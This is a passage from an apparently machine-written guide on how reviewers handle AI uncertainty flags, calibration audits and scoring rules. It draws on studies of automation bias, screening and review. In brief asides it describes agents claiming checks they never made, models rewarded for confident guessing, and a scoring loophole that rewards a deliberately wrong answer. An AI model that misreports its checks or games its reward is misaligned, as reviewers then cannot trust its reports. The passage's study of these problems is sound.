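| Choosing which of many similar items to check | A calibrated percentage for each item, which software sorts or compares with a threshold | High confidence in a wrong item |
| Judging an argument in a text the reader has | A short explanation that cites the passage | A fluent explanation of a wrong answer |
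| Editing a long draft or a program | Highlights on the parts most likely to need changing | Unmarked parts look approved |
| Reviewing a calculation with several steps | A score for each step, with a link to its source | The reader studies the scores and skips the source |
| Briefing many readers in prose | A fixed phrase with its range beside it | Readers use their own meaning of the phrase |
| Repeating one kind of job | The record on similar cases, with the number of cases | Too few cases, or a new model with the old model's record |
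| Answering a single question in a chat | A hedge on the doubtful claim only, with the reason | The reader discards the whole answer |

Some of these matches rest on a single experiment, and the advice on step scores is mainly a precaution against the drop in outside checking. The forms can also work together, as long as each adds something. For the doubtful revenue figure, the assistant might write:

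> This figure is 60% likely to be right. On scanned tables like this one, 31 of the last 50 figures were right. The first digit on page 63 could be a 4 or a 9.

The percentage puts the row in the right place on the analyst's list, and the record gives her a reason to believe the percentage. She learns from the last sentence what to look at when she opens the report. A red cell and the words "low confidence" would add nothing to that.

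## Reviewing work whose uncertainty signals are missing

Most items a reviewer sees have no flag. Assistant B, the best of the three in the spreadsheet example, left 160 of its 200 figures unflagged, and many assistants flag nothing. How far the reviewer can trust an unflagged figure depends on why it has no flag, and she usually can't tell that by looking at it.

### Why an item may have no flag

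When an item has no uncertainty marked, the assistant may have checked it and found nothing wrong, or may never have checked it. The assistant may also have had a doubt that didn't reach the reviewer, perhaps because the form has no field for confidence or because exporting the spreadsheet removed the comments and cell colours.

A figure that B leaves unflagged has a 2.5% chance of being wrong (4 of 160). If an equally accurate assistant flags nothing, each of its figures has a 10% chance of being wrong (20 of 200). A reviewer who trusts the second assistant's figures as much as B's unflagged ones underestimates the risk fourfold. If she accepts all 200, she expects 5 errors but gets 20. At 50 minutes per error, she later loses 1,000 minutes instead of the expected 250.

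| Why the figure has no flag | Chance that it is wrong | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant checked it and found no reason for doubt | 2.5%, if the assistant flags as well as B | Accept it, and check a sample of such figures |
| The assistant never checked it | About 10% | Treat it as unchecked work |
| The assistant had no means of flagging it | 10% on average, but 40% for the figures B would have flagged | Restore the flags, or treat all the figures as unchecked |

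For any assistant, the share of unflagged items that are wrong is

e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

where e is the share of all items that are wrong, d is the share of wrong items that the assistant flags, and f is the share of right items that it flags. B flags 16 of its 20 wrong figures (d = 80%) and 24 of its 180 right ones (f = 13%), which gives 2.5%. If an assistant flags items at random, d and f are equal and the result is simply e. A reviewer therefore learns nothing from a missing flag if the assistant's flags are no better than chance.

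A long stretch without flags can be a warning. B flags one figure in five, so if its flags were independent, 20 figures in a row would go unflagged about 1% of the time. Real doubts tend to cluster, for instance on one blurred scan, so long unflagged runs are more common than that. But 200 figures without a flag almost certainly didn't come from an assistant that flags as B does. The reviewer should find out whether the flags went missing before she treats their absence as a good sign.

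### When some errors carry a warning

People may read a missing flag as approval even when nobody has told them to. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines, after Facebook began attaching warnings to false stories. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so a headline without a warning may be one they approved or one they never saw.

The researchers first showed mathematically that a rational reader should trust untagged headlines more once other headlines carry warning tags. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers accurately check half of all headlines and tag the false ones. An untagged headline is then true with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. The extra trust is justified on average, but readers also give it to false headlines that nobody checked.

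In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some of these people saw a small "disputed" label on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 100, the label lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 3.2 points and raised ratings of untagged ones by 1.1. The second experiment used a prominent red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. A third of the design tested a remedy, a "TRUE" stamp on headlines that had passed a check.

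| Headline | No stamps | Only "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, 38.3% of people thought unstamped headlines had passed a check. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16.0%, and the extra sharing of unstamped false headlines disappeared.

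A warning system that catches few errors can therefore do net harm. In the second experiment, stamping a false headline reduced sharing of it by 13.7 percentage points, but seeing stamps on other headlines increased sharing of an unstamped false headline by 6.4 points. At those rates, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues add that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

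These participants were judging political news, not reviewing AI work, but the remedy still looks worth copying because it removes the ambiguity that causes the problem. An assistant can mark each figure "checked against the segment table", "doubtful" or "not checked", so that no figure is left unmarked. The "checked" mark has to come from a record of the check, since agents often claim checks they never made.

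### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening provides the longest record of trained reviewers working with software that sometimes fails to flag something it should. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom readers don't recall.

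*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output* (2004), an early study by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose the cases so that the software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong place. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks. Their results were surprisingly poor, so 19 other readers judged the same cases without the marks.

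| What the software did | Cancers recalled with the marks | Cancers recalled without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the figures in the last row are 33% and 54%. Part of the 25-point difference may also come from the readers themselves. The two groups were different people, the researchers couldn't assign them at random, and the readers with software did somewhat worse even on the cancers it had marked correctly, although that gap could be due to chance.

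The readers who used the marks had worked with the software before and knew that it caught most cancers. It also marked many harmless areas, about two per case in an earlier evaluation, so a case with no marks was more informative than a case with some. Relying on the absence of marks was reasonable until the software started missing two cancers in three. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

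The problem persists with modern software. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read the same ones with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal cases where it had wrongly marked something, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. So the readers did not simply follow the AI system, but they did miss cancers they had found on their own six weeks earlier.

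The readers always read the cases unaided first, which makes the cause harder to isolate. In the second round, they recalled fewer cases in both groups, as they would have if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The set also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers list the single vendor and the readers' limited experience with AI among the limitations.

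A reader can miss a cancer that the software didn't mark by not looking at it, or by seeing it and assuming the software would have marked anything serious. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers with AI, 0.44 per second against 0.47 without it. They attribute the missed cancers to reduced search, but this difference is very small compared with the fall in sensitivity, and Alberdi and colleagues thought both explanations might apply. A reviewer who sees an odd figure in a spreadsheet and thinks "the assistant would have flagged that" is making the second kind of mistake, and telling her to look more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

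Other studies have found more encouraging results for AI support overall. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that in the same study they also spent less time looking at the breast outside the lesions. A good system can help readers with the many cancers it marks and make them worse at finding the few it doesn't, and the loss doesn't show in an average over all cases.

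In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a decision made by either an AI system or a colleague. When the first decision was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI system than if it came from a colleague. These readers were reviewing an explicit opinion. Readers are more easily swayed by a missing mark, perhaps because it gives them no opinion to disagree with.

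### A confidence score that covers only part of the work

An item can also have an uncertainty signal for one aspect but not for another. In image labelling, a model draws a box around each object and names what is inside it, such as "car" or "cyclist". Human reviewers then correct the labels before developers use them to train other systems. The reviewers usually get a confidence score for the name but none for the position of the box. A box labelled "car" with a score of 99% can still leave out the back third of the car.

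Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested what happens when reviewers do get a signal about position. The 120 participants corrected boxes on street scenes, completing 1,800 image reviews in total. Half saw plain boxes. The others saw boxes whose edges ranged from blue, where the model's uncertainty about position was low, to red, where it was high.

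Without the colours, people often adjusted boxes that already fitted well, and the higher the model's uncertainty about a box, the less likely they were to change it. With the colours, this pattern reversed. Uncertain boxes often surround objects that are partly hidden or blurred, so their errors are both more common and harder to see. Reviewers who check only what catches their eye will tend to miss these errors and find the more obvious ones.

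The colours improved the final labels slightly. The researchers scored each box against a carefully redrawn one, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The model's own boxes scored 86.9%, which reviewers raised to 88.3% without colours and 89.0% with them. Reviewers with colours were also about 7% faster, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. On easy images the colours made no significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, the gain in quality was still statistically significant on the harder images but not over the whole set.

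The spreadsheet can have the same gap. A score labeled only "confidence" may cover the digits but not the choice of revenue line. A label such as "confidence in the digits" would show the analyst that nobody has assessed that choice.

### How a reviewer's own doubt can disappear

A reviewer's own sense that she doesn't know is another signal of uncertainty. If the assistant hasn't flagged a figure but she can't tell whether it is right, she can still look it up or pass it on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that seeing an AI system's answer can remove this safeguard too.

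The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI system, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort.

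In the first experiment, people queried the system live. About 10% of the requests failed, so in the later experiments the researchers showed stored answers instead. In the second, third and fourth experiments, people saw the AI system's answer only if they asked for it, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. The last three experiments also tested incentives. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

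| Experiment | People | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no payment for accuracy | 812 in both rows | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: payment for accuracy | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no payment for accuracy | 843 in both rows | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
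| 3: payment, with reminders | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: answers shown automatically, no payment | 853 in both rows | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: answers shown automatically, payment | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it. In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Having to rate their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer of them declined in that experiment than in the others.

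Payment helped only partly. It made people consult the AI system slightly less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. In Experiments 3 and 4, they also declined somewhat more often. But they were still far less willing to decline than people without AI. Under the payment rule, people with AI in Experiment 3 would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. AI access didn't measurably weaken the effect of payment on declining in any of the three experiments, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would, so the two influences seem to work separately.

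When a reviewer has no idea whether an answer is right, seeing a plausible one on the screen may lead her to approve it instead of looking it up, and with more confidence than she would have had in an answer of her own. Neither the answer nor her approval is flagged as uncertain, so to the next person they look like two independent checks.

The design can't show whether people would decline just as rarely if the AI system were usually right. If they did, that would often be sensible, since the answers they adopted would usually be correct, so the size of the harm in ordinary work is unknown. The researchers tried three newer models, which often got most of these questions right but all failed on the hardest. The questions covered a single, rather trivial subject, and the payments were small. The researchers didn't record whether people looked anything up, and they counted a hesitant guess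 such as "green?" as an answer, so people may have had doubts that the figures don't reflect.

### What it costs to review unexplained work

When an author leaves out the reasons for doubt, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. Software teams have a lot of experience with this, because a programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the program. With AI agents, such changes now take much less effort to write than to review.

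Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review than before. One wrote that it feels unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks complete but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear.

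The survey respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones when the only evidence was that automated tests had passed, though they didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. For a change meant to reorganize code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person wrote it, and 19.7% if an AI system did. Unchanged behaviour is hard to verify from passing tests, which cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. The gap may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation by a human.

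A polished description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change. Now that a model can write one in seconds, reviewers look for signs of understanding that are harder to produce.

| Reason to postpone or skip a review | Respondents |
|---|---|
| A vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| A very large change that nobody has divided into parts | 51.0% |
| No tests, although the change alters behaviour | 51.0% |
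| Unfamiliar code with no context or reasons | 46.4% |
| Failed tests that the author has not tried to fix | 39.7% |

These are opinions, and the survey didn't measure reviewing time. The best behavioural figure that Rahman and colleagues cite comes from an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The increase is modest, and the number of rounds doesn't measure how long each one took.

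The survey suggests an easy first step, which is to return work that lacks the information needed to review it. Suppose the assistant delivers 200 figures without page numbers, and finding the right page adds 2 minutes to each check. Over 40 checks, the analyst would spend 80 extra minutes searching for pages that the assistant had open when it copied the figures. She could instead ask it to add the page numbers in one message. Rahman and colleagues make the related point that even an incomplete change can be easy to review if the author explains its purpose, limits its risks and states what is uncertain.

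### Judging first, then checking the flags

Once the work includes the information she needs, the reviewer should, where feasible, form her own judgment before she sees the assistant's. This takes almost no effort for copied figures. She hides the assistant's column, writes down the figure she finds in the report and then compares the two. For a harder judgment, she writes down her answer and how sure she is. "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer. If the assistant's answer later makes her more confident, she can ask what new evidence it gave her.

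Writing the judgment down probably matters. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before they looked at the software's marks, and they still missed many unmarked cancers. A reader who only looks first can revise her impression without noticing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, whose team suggests that a safer workflow may require an unaided first reading and a record of the reader's impression before she sees the AI output. Recording the first reading is a recommendation that still needs its own test.

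Experience alone does not fully make up for missing uncertainty signals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

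Judging everything independently would take as much effort as doing the work without an assistant. The reviewer can independently judge only the items she has decided to check and the decisions where an error would be especially harmful. In most cases, she would next check the flagged items, in order of expected loss.

### Sampling the unflagged items

The reviewer can't find what the assistant failed to flag by checking only the flagged items. She also has to check some unflagged ones, which software should pick at random. If she picks them herself, she may choose the ones that look odd, and the image-labelling study suggests that these are often not the ones that most need correcting.

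Suppose she checks n unflagged figures and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of 30 or more, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Unflagged items checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
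| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty clean checks are compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5%, which is nearly the rate of an assistant that flags nothing. The reviewer needs about 150 clean checks to show that the rate is no higher than 2%. These figures assume a large supply of similar items. In a batch of only 160, 30 clean checks give a slightly lower limit of 13 errors, or 8.1%.

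A sample of 30 is more useful for deciding which kind of assistant she is working with. The table shows how often each result would occur if the unflagged figures were as reliable as B's, and how often it would occur if they came from an assistant that flags nothing.

| Errors found in 30 checks | Unflagged figures 2.5% wrong | Unflagged figures 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 4% |
| 1 | 36% | 14% |
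| 2 | 13% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 59% |

If she finds three or more errors, which is about 15 times as likely with the second assistant, she should stop treating a missing flag as a sign of quality and check further. If she finds none, that is fairly strong evidence that she is working with the first. If she finds one or two, she can't yet tell which assistant she has and needs a larger sample.

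Sampling B's unflagged figures turns up few errors. If the analyst has time for only 40 checks and moves 10 of them from flagged figures to unflagged ones, she misses about 4 more errors among the flagged figures and finds, on average, a quarter of an error among the unflagged ones. Adding 10 checks, which takes 50 minutes, is better than moving them. Over 15 similar spreadsheets, she would make 150 extra checks of unflagged figures. She would expect to find about 4 errors if their error rate is 2.5% and 15 if it is 10%, which is enough of a difference to tell the two rates apart.

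Pooling the results works only while the assistant and the kind of work stay the same. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers of scans may overlook a change in performance after a software update. She advises each hospital to test its AI system regularly on cases that represent its own patients. A team that changes to a new model should also start a new count, because the old results came from a different assistant.

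All these limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error she checks. If she catches only 70% of them, 30 clean checks are compatible with a true error rate of about 13.6%. This is another reason to hide the assistant's answer while she checks the sample, because an error she approves when the figure looks plausible would count as evidence that the assistant is reliable.

### When the reviewer is an AI system

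Some teams have an AI system review the work first, so that people can concentrate on what remains. In the pull-request survey, 18 of the 200 people who described changes in their reviewing practice mentioned something like this. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired after 50 items, but it may respond to an author's wording as well as to the work.

The evidence on that is mixed, as the results already described for o3's graders and for persuasive but empty replies show. AI reviewers may also have trouble recognising doubt when somebody expresses it. Marcoccia and colleagues had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm which participants' responses were real attempts and which amounted to "I don't know". Both models proved unreliable at this, although two of the researchers, classifying the responses separately, agreed almost completely.

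An AI reviewer should receive the source documents and the record of what the agent did, and judge the work before reading the agent's account of it. A team can test whether wording influences the reviewer by submitting the same flawed work twice, once with a confident report and once with a hesitant one. If the reviewer accepts only the confident version, its approval depends partly on tone, and a person needs to check a sample of the work it approves.

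## Testing and improving a team's calibration

A team has to audit an assistant's past work to find out whether the assistant's stated confidence is calibrated. The audit should cover the people as well as the AI system, because an accurate uncertainty flag doesn't help if the reviewer misreads it.

### How to run an audit

The team first needs a log that records each claim, its stated confidence, the stage of the task, the kind of source and the model version, all before anyone knows the outcome. Each claim has to be specific enough to prove right or wrong, such as "Company D's 2025 revenue was €412 million, without the packaging business" rather than "revenue looks solid". The list of claims should come from the task, for example one per cell of the spreadsheet, so that the assistant doesn't choose what it will be scored on.

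Someone then checks each claim against evidence the assistant didn't produce, such as the annual report itself. The checker shouldn't see the assistant's confidence, since seeing "95%" may make them look less hard for an error. It also helps if a second person checks some of the same claims. If the two often disagree, their verdicts are unreliable, and so is any score based on them.

The log also needs a random sample of unflagged work, and the team has to weight that sample by the share of unflagged work it covers. Suppose the reviewer checks all 40 flagged figures and finds 16 errors, then checks a random 20 of the 160 unflagged figures and finds one error. Each unflagged figure she checked represents eight unflagged figures, so the estimate is 16 + 8 = 24 errors in 200 figures, or 12%. Dividing the 17 errors found by the 60 figures checked would give 28%.

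Finally, the team scores the assistant's answer, the reviewer's own answer and the decision they reach together. The reviewer has to write down her own answer before she sees the assistant's, but she can do this for a random subset of items. Here is what a team might find with 200 items at each stage.

| Stage | Assistant alone | Reviewer alone | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the revenue line | 72% | 90% | 78% |
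| Copying digits from clear tables | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Reading blurred scans | 80% | 63% | 73% |
| All stages | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Working together helps a little with clear tables and does harm elsewhere, although the bottom row shows no overall difference. The reviewer gives up good choices of revenue line when the assistant disagrees, and she overrules the assistant's good readings of blurred scans.

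### A worked example

Suppose the log contains 150 settled claims. The assistant stated 95% confidence in 100 of them, and 82 were right. It stated 70% confidence in the other 50, and 33 were right.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Share right | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 82% | 13 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 |
| 70% | 50 | 66% | 4 points | 6.7 points | 0.6 |

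The expected calibration error is then

ECE = (100 ÷ 150) × 0.13 + (50 ÷ 150) × 0.04 = 0.10

The standard error shows how much the share right would typically vary from one sample of this size to another:

standard error = √(share right × (1 − share right) ÷ number of claims)

Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two standard errors, so the assistant is almost certainly overconfident when it states 95%. Its true accuracy at that level is probably between 73% and 88%. At 70%, chance could easily explain the gap. The audit found no sign of a problem there, but true accuracy could be anywhere from 52% to 78%, so the audit hasn't shown that the assistant is well calibrated at that level.

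### Deciding what to change

The simplest correction is recalibration, which means replacing each stated confidence with the share of claims at that level that were right. The team would read the assistant's 95% as 82% and leave its 70% unchanged. If the assistant uses many different percentages, software can fit a smooth curve to the results, or a series of steps that never goes down as stated confidence rises. Because any correction looks good on the data used to fit it, the team should test it on other claims.

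In the example, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.174 but leaves the AUROC at 0.60, because the same claims still rank highest. To improve the ranking, a team has to base the confidence levels on more information, for instance by having the assistant compare each figure with a second table.

Recalibration can still change what the reviewer does. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error takes 50 minutes to repair, she should check any claim that is less than 90% likely to be correct. Before the audit, she accepted 100 claims at 95% confidence without checking them and expected 5 errors. There were 18, which took 900 minutes to repair, while checking all 100 claims would have taken 500. Recalibration lowers the confidence in these claims to 82%, so she should now check them too.

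The team could instead keep the assistant's numbers and have its software send anything at 95% or below to review. That has the same effect on these claims, but the team should make only one of the two corrections, since making both would correct the same error twice. The team should change the threshold when the audit shows that its time estimates were wrong. If the log shows that a check takes 12 minutes, the threshold falls to 1 − 12 ÷ 50, or 76%, and the reviewer should go back to accepting the claims at 95%, even though 95% overstates their accuracy.

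Sometimes it is better to change who checks what. The reviewer in the table of stages should choose the revenue line herself, before she sees the assistant's choice, and stop overruling the assistant's readings of blurred scans unless she can get a clearer copy. If the rates stayed the same, these changes would raise accuracy from 83% to about 90% without any change to the model.

### How an audit can mislead

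Measuring calibration across all stages of a task together can hide large errors. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in each of 100 copied figures and 100 explanations, and 96 of the figures and 64 of the explanations are right. Overall, 160 of the 200 claims (80%) are right, so the pooled calibration error is zero. But the assistant is underconfident by 16 percentage points on the figures and overconfident by 16 on the explanations. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation between early and late steps of agents' runs.

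Small samples can make a well-calibrated assistant look poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated assistant made only 10 claims at 80% confidence, the share that were correct would differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. With 10 claims at each of several confidence levels near 80%, its ECE would be about 0.10, the same as in the worked example. Estimating the 82% figure to within 5 points either way would take about 230 claims.

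Even 100 claims may provide less evidence than they seem to, because errors in the same report can be correlated. Suppose the claims come from ten reports with ten figures each, and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for effective votes, each report then counts as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent claims, and the whole log counts as about 27. That makes the 13-point gap only about 1.8 standard errors. The team needs more reports before it can be sure it is overconfident, since more figures from the same reports would add little.

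A correction also depends on the mix of work. The 82 right claims might include 57 out of 60 from digital tables (95%) and 25 out of 40 from scans (63%). If 80 of the next 100 claims come from scans, only about 69 will be right, and reading 95% as 82% will overstate their accuracy. Separate corrections for tables and scans would still work if the mix changed. They would also improve the ranking, which a single correction can't do.

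A correction that worked for one model version can fail for the next. If the new version's claims made with 95% confidence are right 94% of the time, the old correction would still send all 100 such claims to review. The reviewer would spend 500 minutes finding 6 errors that would have taken 300 minutes to repair. Because the outcomes in the old log are already known, the team can run the new version on the same tasks and score it before switching.

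### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Besides correcting a model's numbers from outside through recalibration, developers can train the model to give better ones, but the usual way of grading models works against this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining how errors arise. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of all the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

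Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" to such questions. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so declining never scores better than guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 70 if it declines those 30 and 76 on average if it guesses, but guessing also gives its user an average of 24 confident errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

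Training on human ratings adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model can get a higher reward for sounding sure than for being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose the kind of penalty described earlier, set to match a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

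p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because −pt appears on both sides. The table shows the average value of an answer at different thresholds.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% sure | Expected score, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
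| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With t = 0.9, the model that guesses on 30 questions scores 76 − 24 × 9 = −140, while the one that declines still scores 70.

Earlier tests had used penalties, but Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into each question's instructions, so that one model can be best at every threshold without having to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. They also want the rule in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate test of honesty would do little good if developers kept choosing models by scores that reward guessing.

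The scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and it has no way to score a partly right answer with a well-placed hedge. Announcing a penalty also doesn't make a model's confidence accurate, as the below-zero scores described earlier show.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

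reward = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating the true 60% gives the highest average score. In general, an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model states p, so the model also maximizes its average score by giving the answer most likely to be right.

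The choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest answer would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the Brier version as a drop-in replacement for right-or-wrong rewards and gives this loophole as the reason for using a bounded score.

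Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
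|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced a model much like Assistant A. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as for a model that gives 100% confidence to every answer and is right 63% of the time. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The error on the other datasets was 0.21, so a team whose work differs from the training questions would still have to audit. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

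Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than the new reward did. The prompt reduced the model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. On mathematics, a second model trained to predict errors matched the Brier-trained model's calibration error (0.10) and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), though running two models takes more computation.

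Zhang and colleagues describe two other approaches. One teaches a model to decline when it is unsure, then restores the general abilities it lost in the process. The other changes the training loss to favour high uncertainty on wrong predictions. Like the fine-tuning for escalation described earlier, these methods build caution into the model, so they need testing on work unlike the training examples.

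### Training on what readers conclude

A paragraph about a company may contain ten claims, some hedged with "probably" and others unhedged. A single confidence number can't cover them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at this problem, scored text by its effect on readers. It defines a model as calibrated if people make calibrated forecasts after reading its text.

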